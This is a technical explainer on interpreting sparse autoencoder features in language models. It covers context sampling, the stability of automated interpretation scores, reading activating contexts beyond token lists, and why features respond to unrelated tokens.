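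Comparing the two scores works less well for rarer tokens. Suppose a feature is active on "bank" only in passages about rivers, and its description is just "the word 'bank'". Random inactive passages almost never contain that word, so the description would score highly on both tests. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random inactive passages can't show whether a feature responds to a token in general or only in certain contexts. Passages where the token occurs but the feature is inactive would show this. As a related approach, the researchers suggest looking for counterexamples among features with similar decoder directions.

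The mix of test passages also determines what counts as a good score. In the test that Karvonen and colleagues use, a feature is usually inactive on all ten random passages and active on the other four. A scorer that always answered "inactive" would be right on 10 of the 14 passages, so a useless description could get 0.71 if the score is the share of correct answers. The four active passages are also mostly ones where the feature activates strongly, so the score barely tests how well a description fits weak activations.

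### Top examples or a broader sample?

Paulo and colleagues compared three sampling schemes on an SAE with about 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B. They recorded activations on 10 million tokens of web text, and for each feature they showed the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 contexts of 32 tokens. They then tested each description on 100 activating contexts, ten from each decile, and 100 inactive ones. These are the median scores:

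| Contexts shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Uniform random | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Stratified by decile | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| None (random description) | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The scores differ less between schemes than between features. With decile sampling, the middle half of the fuzzing scores runs from 0.69 to 0.87. The test also favours the broader schemes, because it takes its activating contexts from all ten deciles, as those schemes do. Top examples did best on another score, which compares the embedding of a description with those of the passages, with 0.70 against 0.66 and 0.68.

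The averages don't show a trade-off that Paulo and colleagues describe. Descriptions based on top examples are concise, specific and better at ruling out inactive text, but they miss many of the weaker activations. Random sampling produces descriptions that cover more of the activating contexts but sometimes cover the strongest ones less well. Paulo and colleagues warn that stratified sampling can produce descriptions too broad to be meaningful.

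That last warning seems to apply to random sampling as well. A decile sample has the same average composition as a uniform random one, and their scores are nearly identical. Paulo and colleagues' example of an overly vague description comes from random sampling. Overly broad descriptions seem to be a risk with any sample that consists mostly of weak activations.

In one of their examples, the broader sample gives a clearly better description. The feature's top contexts are about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect, and the description based on them scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. A random sample of contexts also contained "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and a description that included these scored 0.95 and 0.93. Someone who had read only the top contexts would have given the feature one clear meaning and had no explanation for "Buffy" further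 down its token list.

In another example, the top contexts are better. They led to a description about food and leftovers, which scores 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. A random sample led to a vague description about words near prepositions and articles, which scores 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection. Features are often less specific at low activations, but the test results suggest that this one is about food even when it is weakly active. A detection score of 0.89 on 200 passages means 178 correct answers, and at most 100 of those can be for inactive passages. The food description therefore identified at least 78 of the 100 activating contexts, which came equally from all ten deciles. Most of the weak contexts must have been recognisably about food too, and the explainer missed the pattern in the random sample.

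These examples suggest reading both the top contexts and a random sample. The top contexts make a pattern easier to notice, and the random sample shows whether it extends to the rest of the feature's activity. Reading many more contexts seems to help less. The median fuzzing score was 0.73 with 10 examples, 0.74 with 20, 0.76 with 40 and 0.75 with 60. A better reader might not help much either, since on 100 features, descriptions written by people scored about the same as those written by Llama 3.1 70B.

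For some features, no sample of contexts gives a simple description. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes Gemma produce words associated with reputation. The passages that activate it have little in common except that such a word is likely to come next, so a reader who looks only at those passages may think the feature mixes unrelated things.

### The corpus limits what there is to read

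A sampling scheme can only choose from the contexts in the corpus. In the 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues used, an average of 30% of the features in each layer's SAE were active at most 200 times, including the 15% that were never active. When they switched to the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data, these figures fell to 15% and 1%. Using windows of 1,024 tokens instead of 256 also helped, leaving only 5% of the features never active. Many features that seemed dead were therefore inactive only because the sample lacked the right kind of text or the windows were too short.

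Smaller samples make this worse. A feature that is active 200 times in 10 million tokens would be active about 40 times in the 2 million tokens that Karvonen and colleagues use, and about six times in the 320,000 tokens of each corpus that van der Ben and colleagues use. With six activations, all the sampling schemes select nearly the same passages, and the token list is mostly noise.

A corpus can also give a clear but misleading picture of what a feature or neuron does. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this in BERT, an early language model from Google, before researchers used SAEs on language models. They used about 625,000 sentences from four datasets and read the ten sentences from each dataset that activated a neuron most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Those from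 Wikipedia passages began with dates and described historical events. In those from novels, characters took things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Any one of these lists would have looked like good evidence that the neuron had a single meaning.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets. Two annotators read each set of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top sentences or random ones. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, 82% of those for random directions in BERT's activation space, and only 14% of the sets of random sentences. So a coherent list of top examples was not evidence that a neuron was more meaningful than an arbitrary direction.

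Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. The datasets occupy separate regions of the activation space, so the furthest sentences along a direction come from a different neighbourhood in each dataset. Sentences close together in that space tend to be similar, so the top ten often share a theme even if the direction doesn't represent it. Annotators may also see patterns that aren't there.

Their results are about neurons and sentence vectors, so they don't show how often this happens with SAE features, which are trained to be sparse. But van der Ben and colleagues give an example in an SAE for Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. The explainer described one feature as titles and headings when it read contexts from the Pile, as the ends of phrases with C4 (a collection of web pages), as passive constructions with Wikipedia, and as assembly language with GitHub code.

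Some of these descriptions may reflect the corpus more than the feature. Van der Ben and colleagues print descriptions of four features on all four corpora, and for three of the features, the GitHub description is about assembly language. The simplest explanation is that the GitHub sample contained a lot of assembly code. The remaining feature looks more coherent. Its Pile contexts are about bacteria and infections, while its GitHub contexts are about computer viruses. A reader with only one of these corpora would have labeled it too narrowly.

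### How much do the scores change when the sample changes?

Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much the results of automated interpretation depend on choices like these. They used two SAEs, one for Apertus-8B and one for Pythia-160M, and aimed for about 250 active features from each. They scored the descriptions by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, then repeated the procedure, varying one factor at a time: the corpus (the Pile, C4, Wikipedia or GitHub code), the random draw of contexts (five draws), the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini) and the wording (the original description and three paraphrases). The scorer was always Gemini Flash.

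They measure stability with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variance in scores comes from lasting differences between features. It is 1 if every feature keeps its score when the conditions change, and about 0 if the old scores don't help predict the new ones. They consider anything below 0.5 poor. In the table, the first number is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

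| What changes | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of contexts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Except for fuzzing, the choice of text matters much more than which model writes the description or how it is worded. A feature with a high simulation score on one draw of text is hardly more likely than other features to have a high score on the next.

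Each of the five draws consists of ten contexts picked at random from the feature's 100 highest, so the second row of the table shows the effect of chance within a single sampling scheme, not the effect of changing schemes. For many features, those 100 contexts may have included inactive text. In the corpus experiment, only 143 of the 258 Pythia features had ten or more activating contexts in the Pile sample.

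Van der Ben and colleagues also estimate how much of the variance comes from each of these four choices and from the SAE's architecture. In the paper's text, the draw accounts for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia, and for 67% of the variance in purity on Pythia and 62% on Apertus. The appendix table gives 50%, 63% and 62%, but the draw is the largest source in both versions. For detection, the corpus is the largest source, at 60% on Pythia and 46% on Apertus in the appendix. Architecture contributes at most 3%, except for detection on Apertus, where it contributes 15%. These shares add up to about 100% without counting differences between features, so they seem to cover only the variance from these five sources, not all the variance in the scores.

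The small share for architecture is consistent with Karvonen and colleagues' remark that SAE designs are often hard to distinguish by automated interpretation. If a design in one paper scores slightly higher than a different design in another paper, the reason may be that the two groups sampled different text.

### Unstable scores and stable descriptions

A feature's score can vary even when its description barely changes. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to almost the same description, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. The detection score was 0.65 every time, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Because the descriptions were so similar, van der Ben and colleagues attribute the variation to the passages used for scoring. This is a serious problem for comparing scores, but less so for learning what the feature means.

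They also argue that descriptions stay similar under all conditions, even when the scores don't. Their evidence is the cosine similarity between embeddings of the descriptions, which averages 0.88 to 0.89 between draws and 0.82 to 0.84 between corpora. But the four descriptions of the Apertus feature above, which range from titles to assembly language, have an average similarity of 0.81 and no common subject. A similarity of 0.82 to 0.84 is therefore weak evidence that two descriptions agree. The descriptions are probably fairly stable between draws, but the data don't show that they are stable between corpora.

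Some of the instability in simulation may come from how van der Ben and colleagues ran it. They define simulation as a prediction for every token, but in the prompt they print, they ask for one number per passage. This leaves far fewer numbers to correlate, which makes the result noisier.

The mean simulation score over all features also varies between draws more than chance can easily explain. In the five draws, it was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 on Apertus. If each feature were sampled independently, the means over 159 or more features would differ by only a few hundredths. They differ by more than 0.5, in almost the same pattern for two unrelated models, so something must have affected all the features in a draw at once. One possibility is a shared random seed that picked the same positions from each feature's ranked list.

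This shift makes the draw look more important than it otherwise would, but the scores would still be unstable without it. The order of the features also changed, which a shift that is the same for every feature can't cause. A rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations suggests that removing the shift would raise the intraclass correlation for simulation only to about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus.

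The low figures for fuzzing may have a different cause. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that fuzzing is unreliable under every kind of change, but their mean fuzzing scores are all between 0.51 and 0.57, barely better than guessing. Paulo and colleagues report a median of about 0.76. If nearly all features have the same score, the intraclass correlation has few lasting differences between features to measure. The result may therefore apply only to van der Ben and colleagues' version of the test.

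### Do the same features come out on top?

Researchers often use these scores to pick a few interpretable features for closer study, so van der Ben and colleagues also checked whether the same ten features scored highest each time. These rankings compare features by how well their descriptions score. They don't rank the tokens within each feature, so they aren't direct evidence about whether a feature's token list is stable.

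With simulation, the top ten features from different draws overlapped 0.82 times as much as expected by chance on Pythia and 0.97 times as much on Apertus, so choosing features this way is close to choosing at random. Fuzzing did best here, with overlaps of 6.2 and 4.5 times chance, respectively, although it did poorly in the rest of the study.

Van der Ben and colleagues regard the Pile and C4 as general web text, and report that the two corpora's top ten features for simulation overlap less than chance would predict, at 0.68 times the chance level on both models. Their appendix gives 0.68 for Pythia and 0.97 for Apertus as averages over all pairs of corpora. These numbers depend on very few features. With about 190 features in the comparison, two random top tens share about half a feature on average, or about three in total over the six pairs of corpora, and a result of 0.68 corresponds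 to about two. The confidence interval for Pythia runs from 0 to 2.63, so the data show no detectable agreement beyond chance, but they don't establish that agreement is below chance. The claim also doesn't extend to the other scores. For detection, the overlap between corpora was 4.3 times chance on Pythia and 9.2 times on Apertus.

Results can differ between corpora because the corpora contain different text, even when the method is sound. A feature for legal phrases should have few good examples in source code, so its rank should fall there. Van der Ben and colleagues accept this but argue that it can't explain a disagreement between two collections as similar as the Pile and C4. Their argument is reasonable, but the Pile also contains scientific papers and program code, so some features may still have much better examples in one collection than in the other.

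### Reducing the noise

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring with several draws before interpreting a difference. They also ask researchers to report the corpus, the number of contexts and how they chose them, the number of draws, the explainer, and at least one measure of stability. The choice of passages affects even intruder detection, which needs no description. In that test, a judge looks for the odd passage in a set.

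A larger test would probably remove much of the noise in detection scores. Van der Ben and colleagues use ten active and ten inactive passages per feature, so one changed answer moves the score by 0.05. This shift is about as large as the standard deviation of detection scores between features in their draw experiment, so one answer can move an average feature well up or down the ranking. With 100 passages of each kind, as in the tests by Paulo and colleagues, one changed answer moves the score by 0.005.

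## When must the contexts be read as well as the token list?

Some researchers still name features by their tokens alone. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) describes an SAE with 131,072 features for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Each feature's label consists of the five tokens with the highest maximum activations in about 83.5 million tokens of mathematical text. Labels like these are easy to produce, and they work well for a feature that responds to certain tokens wherever they occur. For other features they can mislead. The tokens may look unrelated even though something in the surrounding text connects them, or they may look uniform and hide that the feature responds to them only in one setting.

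### What unrelated tokens can have in common

Some features respond to the previous token. Neel Nanda describes one in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, from an SAE he trained on a one-layer model. The feature is active on the token after "de", "se" or "le", with a preference for "de". Almost any word can follow "de", so a list of the activating tokens could contain names, nouns and fragments with no common meaning. The contexts would show the pattern, because the token just before each activating token would usually be one of those three.

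Features that depend on a few specific previous tokens may be uncommon. The research group EleutherAI searched a random sample of GPT-2 features for those with at most 20 different previous tokens and found only a handful. However, this filter would miss a feature that responds after a large class of words, such as all transitive verbs.

Other features track a position in a phrase. *Tokenized SAEs* prints the contexts of one that it calls a direct object feature. Here are five of them, lined up at the object:

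| Before | Object | After |
|---|---|---|
| a great lounge to keep | you | entertained all night |
| The option to Keep | the | articles or cancel |
| in hopes they will keep | them | in mind during debate |
| You are keeping | it | alive and thriving |
| Can we keep | this | party going |

The middle column alone looks like a list of common function words. The left column shows the connection, but the label may be too broad, because every printed context contains a form of "keep". The object always comes immediately after the verb, so these contexts fit a feature for "the token after 'keep'" just as well. Phrases like "keep quiet", where the next word isn't an object, would help distinguish the two. Position can also mean the distance from the start of the text. EleutherAI found features that depend on this distance, mostly in early layers, but they made up less than 0.1% of the features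 in any layer.

A topic or format can also connect the tokens, as it does for the DNA feature that Bricken and colleagues analysed. Nanda found a feature for headlines and title case, which can activate on words from any subject. Capital letters would be the only clue in its token list, and lowercasing the tokens, a common way to merge variants, would remove it.

A feature may respond to only one sense of an ambiguous word, and only the contexts can show whether it does. For example, an invented list of "bank", "mouth", "bed" and "current" looks mixed until the contexts show that every passage is about a river. A real feature may not separate the senses of a word. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, show a feature that is active on "wait" both when a writer is reconsidering a plan and when the word has nothing to do with reasoning.

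Finally, the tokens may have nothing in common except what is likely to come next. EleutherAI gives an example of a feature from Pythia, a family of open language models, that is active mostly on function words and punctuation. The tokens before them have no pattern, but the ten tokens the feature promotes most are all forms of "she" and "her". When the explainer, Llama 3 70B, reached this list, it changed its description to include female pronouns.

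The "reputation" feature that Paulo and colleagues found in Gemma 2 9B is a similar case. Its description gets a detection score of only 0.6, little better than guessing. They call it an output feature, meaning one whose effect on the model's output is easy to describe. To describe it from its inputs, a reader would have to work out when the model predicts a word about reputation, which means reproducing much of the model's computation. In their experiments, descriptions of a feature's effect on output tended to score slightly better for features with low fuzzing scores.

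### Why the cause must come before the token

Most current language models process text from left to right. Their attention mechanism, which brings information from other tokens into a token's vector, can use earlier positions but not later ones. If the tokens of a text are w₁, w₂, and so on, the activation vector at position t is therefore a function of the first t tokens only:

xₜ = f(w₁, …, wₜ)

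The SAE computes the feature's activation from xₜ, so the activation depends only on the tokens up to and including position t. Replacing the text after position t would leave the activation at t unchanged, apart from small rounding differences. When a feature is active on "you" in "keep you entertained", the cause can be "you", "keep" or something earlier, but it can't be "entertained".

The text after the token is still worth reading, because it can show what the model was about to predict. Nanda found a feature that is active on phrases like "and I" and promotes "'ll". If "'ll" often follows in the feature's top contexts, that is a clue to what the feature does, even though the "'ll" can't have activated it. Later text can affect activation in BERT, which uses text on both sides of a token, and in SAEs that average over a whole passage.

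### When a uniform list hides a condition

Even a clean token list can be misleading. EleutherAI describes a feature, which it credits to Gao et al. (2024), that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Someone who read only the token list would label it "the word 'stop'". That label covers nearly all of the feature's activations, but also many occurrences of "stop" where the feature is inactive. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it misses the activations after "won't".

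If a token has a strong maximum activation but a low firing rate, the feature probably depends on something besides the token, though these numbers don't show what. Suppose "stop" occurs 1,000 times in a corpus, including 80 times after "don't" or "won't". The feature is active on 76 of those 80 occurrences and on 4 of the other 920. Its firing rate on "stop" is then only 8%, although "stop" may well top the list by maximum activation. Splitting the occurrences by the preceding word gives a rate of 95% after "don't" or "won't" and 0.4% elsewhere.

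### A procedure for reading contexts

A reader should first check whether the tokens alone are enough to activate the feature. EleutherAI's test for this selects features with at most 20 different tokens among the top 80% of their activations. It puts each token into two sequences, each with 19 random tokens, and measures how often the feature is active. In GPT-2, a substantial share of the features in early layers passed, so their token lists describe them fairly well. However, any activation above zero counts as a pass, so it helps to compare the activation's strength with its strength in ordinary text. The token's position also matters, because if the token comes first, all the random tokens come after it and can't affect the feature's activation on it.

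A failed test is a good reason to read the contexts, but it doesn't prove that the feature needs a particular context. Random tokens are very unlike the text researchers train SAEs on, and in a top-k SAE they may activate other features strongly enough to push this one out of the top k.

The contexts are easiest to compare when they are lined up at the activating token, as in the "keep" table. The reader can then look down the column just before the token, and then the one before that, for a repeated word, grammatical role or punctuation mark. Counting the previous tokens and scoring them by lift also helps.

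If nothing close to the token explains the activation, the next step is to show more of the preceding text. Paulo and colleagues give their explainer passages of 32 tokens, in which the activating token can be anywhere. If its position is evenly distributed, a quarter of the passages have fewer than eight tokens before it. The model processes 256 tokens at a time, so the cause may be more than 200 tokens before the start of the passage. Paulo and colleagues expect their method to miss features that depend on long contexts. They found that slightly changing the passage length made little difference to the scores, but the scores are averaged over more than 500 features, so a few long-range features would hardly affect them.

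A pattern in the activating contexts may be just as common where the feature is inactive, so it needs to be checked against other passages. The most useful are those that contain the same token but don't activate the feature. For the "stop" feature, these would include "please stop" and "bus stop". If the pattern appears in nearly all of the active passages and almost none of the inactive ones, it is probably part of the explanation, or at least closely related to it.

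The last step is to change the text and measure the activation again. Three short phrases are enough to distinguish the simplest explanations of the "stop" feature:

| The feature requires | "don't stop" | "please stop" | "don't worry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| the word "stop" | active | active | inactive |
| "don't" just before | active | inactive | active |
| both | active | inactive | inactive |

Further changes can make the explanation more exact. Many tokenizers split "don't" and "won't" into two tokens each, the second being "'t". Testing "can't stop" would therefore show whether the feature responds to "'t" or only to these two words. EleutherAI suggests producing such changes automatically, either by replacing the activating token with a synonym that doesn't activate the feature or by having another model rewrite the words around it.

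If the preceding text shows no pattern at any length, the reader should look at the promoted tokens. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) defines an input score that compares them with the activating tokens. The score is based on the most strongly activating token from each of 20 to 100 sentences, and equals the share of these tokens that are also among the feature's top promoted tokens. A feature that is active on "I" and promotes "'ll" would score low. A low score is a reason to read both lists, but a high one doesn't make the contexts unnecessary. The DNA feature would probably score high because it promotes the same kind of fragments that activate it, but it also depends on the format of the text.

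### A prompt that puts tokens first

When a language model writes the descriptions, how much it uses the contexts depends on its prompt. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, print a prompt with an explicit rule. Their main method finds groups of neurons that tend to be active together and doesn't use an SAE, but they use the same prompt for the SAEs they trained as a comparison. The model receives a feature's strongest tokens with their contexts and scores. If the tokens are mostly identical or closely related, it must describe only the tokens and "not mention or utilize the contexts". If the tokens are unrelated, it must look for a semantic, syntactic or structural pattern in the contexts. In both cases it must choose the simplest and most obvious connection.

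Top contexts often have something in common by coincidence, and annotators have seen patterns even in the top sentences for random directions in BERT. EleutherAI also found that giving the explainer more information didn't significantly improve its scores. The models tended to focus on irrelevant details, which led to vague descriptions. Favouring the simplest connection should reduce this problem, and the explainer would still read the contexts for a feature like the one that follows "de".

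The rule fails for features like the one for "stop", because the explainer sees a uniform token list and doesn't read the contexts. One label that Shafran and colleagues print, 'The word "resonate"', may have this problem. The three contexts beside it are about innovation that resonates, something that captivates the eye while "resonating with" something else, and a campaign that would resonate more strongly. All three appear to use the word figuratively. The feature may respond to "resonate" in general, or only to this sense and not to a bell or a guitar string. It may not have been possible to tell which from the data, which consisted of 200 generated sentences, ten for each of 20 concepts.

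Shafran and colleagues' test of the descriptions isn't well suited to finding such errors either. A language model writes five sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones. For each sentence, the researchers take the highest cosine similarity between the feature and any token's activations. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the fitting sentences' average to the neutral sentences' average, so a score above zero supports the description. But the neutral sentences must be about an unrelated topic and contain no related tokens, so none of them would contain "stop".

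Suppose the similarity is 0.6 for "stop" after "don't", 0.2 for "stop" elsewhere and 0.1 for neutral text. If only one of the five sentences that fit the description contains "don't stop", their average is 0.28, which is 2.8 times the neutral average. The incomplete description therefore gets a clearly positive score. The correct description would get a ratio of 6, but nobody could tell from the 2.8 that a better description existed.

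It would be better to keep the order and add a check. After describing the tokens, the explainer could look for several passages where the same tokens occur but the feature is inactive. If it finds hardly any, the short description is enough. Otherwise, it has to read them to find out how they differ from the passages where the feature is active.

*SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) uses a prompt that relies less on any one kind of evidence. The explainer considers the activating tokens, the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses, and the depth of the layer, since features in deep layers are more often about output. Labels for output features begin with "Say", as in "Say however". If neither the activations nor the outputs are coherent, the explainer must answer "Uninterpretable". Shafran and colleagues ask for a connection in every case, which may encourage the explainer to invent one.

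### Giving a whole passage one activation

Wang and colleagues divide text into chunks, average the activation vectors of all the tokens in each chunk, and give the SAE only this average. Each feature then has one activation per chunk rather than one per token, so it has no token list and a reader can interpret it only from passages.

These SAEs were trained on chunks of 32 to 512 tokens, using a layer of the Qwen3.5-9B-Base model, and their features were described and scored using 128-token passages. The Mean-Chunk version reconstructs the average vector it receives, while Cross-Chunk predicts the average vector of a neighbouring chunk from the same document. The exact wording of a chunk often helps little in predicting its neighbour, so Cross-Chunk should favour features for the subject the two chunks share. A third version combines the two objectives.

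Wang and colleagues compared these SAEs with two that work on single tokens: BatchTopK, a variant of the top-k design, and Temporal, which also encourages neighbouring tokens to have similar features. They had a language model examine 1,000 random features from each SAE, using ten strong contexts per feature. A feature passed if one semantic or functional concept explained at least six of its contexts and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, was enough to explain them. For Mean-Chunk, 348 features passed, compared with 172 for BatchTopK, but almost two thirds of the Mean-Chunk features failed.

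Cross-Chunk did best at matching passages that came from the same document but shared few words. It ranked the right passage in the top five of 749 candidates 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for Temporal, the better of the two token-level SAEs.

For each SAE, Wang and colleagues selected a feature that detected backtracking, where a writer revises an earlier choice. They then had a language model write new passages that kept the backtracking but avoided words like "wait". The Mean-Chunk feature detected 66% of these passages, while both token-level features detected less than 5%. But the test was especially hard for the token-level SAEs, because the new passages also left out the words that had activated their features. On the original passages, which covered five kinds of reasoning, Temporal had the highest detection rate.

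The results also depend on how documents are scored. A document's score was its highest activation on any token for the token-level SAEs and on any chunk for the others. When Wang and colleagues averaged the token-level features over 128-token chunks too, and adjusted the detection thresholds to match, BatchTopK's detection rate on the original backtracking passages fell by 31 percentage points. Its rate of correctly rejecting passages that contained the cue words without any backtracking rose by 24 points.

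The overall score averages how often an SAE detects reasoning without cue words and how often it rejects cue words without reasoning. Across all five kinds of reasoning, BatchTopK scores 46.6% and Temporal 25.9%, while three settings of the combined chunk-level SAE score between 59.2% and 64.0%. A detector that never responded would score 50%, because it would detect no reasoning but reject every false cue. The chunk-level SAEs beat that by only 9.2 to 14.0 percentage points.

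Averaging also removes detail. A feature active on only one token in a chunk of 128 contributes 1/128 as much to the average vector as it does at that token. A chunk-level SAE is therefore poorly suited to finding features for the word after "de" or the object of "keep", and better suited to finding topics, formats and patterns of reasoning that extend over many tokens. It also learns a new set of features, so readers can't use it to interpret an existing token-level feature.

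## Why does one feature activate on unrelated tokens?

Many strange token lists make sense once the contexts show that the tokens share a setting, a neighbouring token or a likely next word. Other lists stay mixed because the feature activates on tokens with different meanings in unrelated passages. This can result from the geometry of the model's activations, the size or sparsity of the SAE, its training data, or a few tokens with abnormally large activation vectors.

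### Overlapping directions

Take a feature whose encoder direction w has length one and whose bias is −2:

a = max(0, w·x − 2)

Suppose the feature's own concept lies exactly along w, while an unrelated concept's direction has a cosine of 0.3 with w. At strength s, the unrelated concept adds 0.3s to w·x.

| What the activation vector contains | w·x | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Own concept at strength 5 | 5 | 3 |
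| Unrelated concept at strength 5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Unrelated concept at strength 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Unrelated concept at strength 20 | 6 | 4 |
| Four unrelated concepts at strength 5, each with cosine 0.3 | 6 | 4 |

The unrelated concept has no effect below a strength of about 6.7. Above 16.7, it outranks the feature's own concept at strength 5, so its tokens can appear at the top of the list. The last row shows that concepts can activate the feature together even when each is too weak to do so alone. A reader looking for one subject in such passages might not find any.

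Raising the threshold removes unrelated concepts only when they are weak. With a bias of −4, the unrelated concept at strength 10 no longer activates the feature. At strength 20 it still gives 2, while the feature's own concept gives only 1, so the unrelated activation is now twice as large instead of a third larger. Dividing w·x by the length of x works better, because it gives 1 for the feature's own concept and 0.3 for the unrelated one at any strength. Real activation vectors contain many concepts at once, so these ratios would be lower in practice, but tokens that activate the feature through a strong unrelated concept should still stand out by their long vectors and low ratios.

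Training can reduce the problem by turning the encoder vector w away from interfering concepts, but w can't be at right angles to every other concept if the model represents far more concepts than its vectors have dimensions.

Overlap may also be most common between concepts that rarely occur together. Bricken and colleagues found that the neuron whose activity best matches their Arabic-script feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages. They consider this natural because languages are almost mutually exclusive. A passage is rarely in both Korean and Arabic, so the model seldom has to separate their contributions to one vector. If SAE features inherit some of this overlap, tokens listed together for a feature would tend to come from very different texts.

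### Weak activations are less specific

A small overlap usually produces a small activation, so mixed meanings should be most common where a feature is only weakly active. Bricken and colleagues could measure this for the Arabic feature because a program can recognise Arabic script by its own range of character codes.

| Tokens counted | Share in Arabic script | Lift |
|---|---|---|
| All training tokens | 0.13% | 1 |
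| Feature barely active | 25% | about 190 |
| Feature active at any strength | 81% | about 620 |
| Activation above 5 | 98% | about 750 |

Three quarters of the tokens that barely activate the feature are not Arabic, so the feature would look very noisy in a list drawn only from that range. But Arabic is about 190 times as common there as in ordinary text. When each token is weighted by its activation, most of the feature's total activity falls on Arabic.

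Some of a feature's activation on unrelated tokens seems to depend on the particular training run. Bricken and colleagues trained a second model on the same data from a different random start and found a counterpart of the Arabic feature in its SAE. The two features' activations have a correlation of 0.91, but the second feature is more specific to Arabic at activations between 0 and 1.

An imperfect test can make a feature look more mixed than it is. For the DNA feature, ten random examples with activations above 6 were all DNA sequences. The program that checked for DNA rejected many examples with weaker activations, but it missed DNA sequences containing punctuation, spaces or gaps, which the feature activated on.

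Templeton and colleagues had no such program for the more abstract features of Claude 3 Sonnet, so they asked Claude 3 Opus to rate about 1,000 activations of each of four features, from 0 for text unrelated to the feature's description to 3 for a clear match. The strongest activations all matched well, and the ratings fell as the activations became weaker. Since the researchers had picked features that were easy to interpret, these ratings don't show how specific a typical feature is.

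They suggest several reasons for the decline. Activation strength may represent the model's confidence that a concept is present, or the feature may respond weakly to related ideas. The SAE may have separated the concepts poorly, or their directions may interfere. The description may also be slightly wrong, which would be easier to notice in weak examples. For instance, their "transit infrastructure" feature is weakly active on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for which parts. This looks like an error under that label, but it would fit a broader concept of passing through something.

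Templeton and colleagues report that setting small activations to zero can make features more specific without adding much reconstruction error, so the SAE evidently doesn't need many of these weak activations. The strongest activations have the greatest effect on the model's output, so unrelated tokens among the weak ones matter less for explaining what the model does than for compiling a list of tokens that activate the feature.

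### False positives of the "board" feature

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) examines the weak activations of one feature from an SAE trained on the output of an attention layer in a small two-layer language model. The feature is active when the model should predict "board" by induction, which means repeating a pair of tokens that appeared earlier. If a text contains "blackboard" and later "black", the second "black" activates the feature. The feature can therefore activate on any word that precedes "board", so its tokens look unrelated even when it is working as described.

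They first tested two other explanations. In a repeated sequence of random tokens, the feature was active only before a repeated "board", so it doesn't respond to repetition in general. It was also inactive in a sentence about fingernails on a "chalk", where the model confidently predicts "board" without having seen it earlier. When they added "chalkboard" earlier in the sentence, the feature became active.

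A program that checked for the exact pattern agreed with the feature at high activations, but at lower ones the feature often activated where the program did not detect the pattern. Kissane and colleagues give three explanations. First, the program was too strict. When they read medium-strength examples, they found looser cases of the pattern that it had missed. Second, the SAE was too small, with about 16,000 features for a model with about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. They identified 586 other features that seemed to predict specific tokens by induction, and 450 of these features passed a test of that behaviour. If the model can do this for most tokens, many tokens have no feature of their own, and the SAE may rebuild them from a mixture of features made for other tokens. Third, overlap between feature directions should produce some weak activations regardless.

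Only the first explanation is based on examples that Kissane and colleagues inspected. The other two are reasonable expectations, but the study doesn't measure how many false positives each accounts for. Another result supports the label at high activations. When they traced the feature's activation back to earlier tokens in the text, "board" tokens accounted for most of the variance in activation, and for more than 99.9% of it at activations above 5.

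### Too few features, or too few at once

A toy model makes it easier to see how a small SAE mixes concepts, because the true concepts are known. Suppose that medicine and insurance have directions at right angles, and that each has strength 1 whenever it is present. Of the passages that contain at least one of them, 40% are only about medicine, 20% are only about insurance, and 40% are about both. The SAE has just one feature available, with decoder direction d = (d₁, d₂) of length one. If the activation is always the best possible, the average squared error is

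1.4 − (0.8d₁² + 0.8d₁d₂ + 0.6d₂²)

A feature that represents only medicine has d = (1, 0) and an error of 0.6. Mixing the two concepts, which researchers call hedging, gives the lowest error, 0.29, at d ≈ (0.79, 0.62). The feature's activation is then 1.40 on passages about both, 0.79 on passages about medicine alone, and 0.62 on passages about insurance alone.

The middle term of the formula comes from the passages that contain both concepts. If the concepts never occurred together, this term would be zero and the best single feature would represent only medicine. Hedging therefore adds tokens from concepts that often occur with the main one. These tokens can look unrelated in a list, but the strongest contexts would contain both subjects. In this toy model, a second feature would let the SAE represent medicine and insurance separately with no error, which is why a wider SAE can help.

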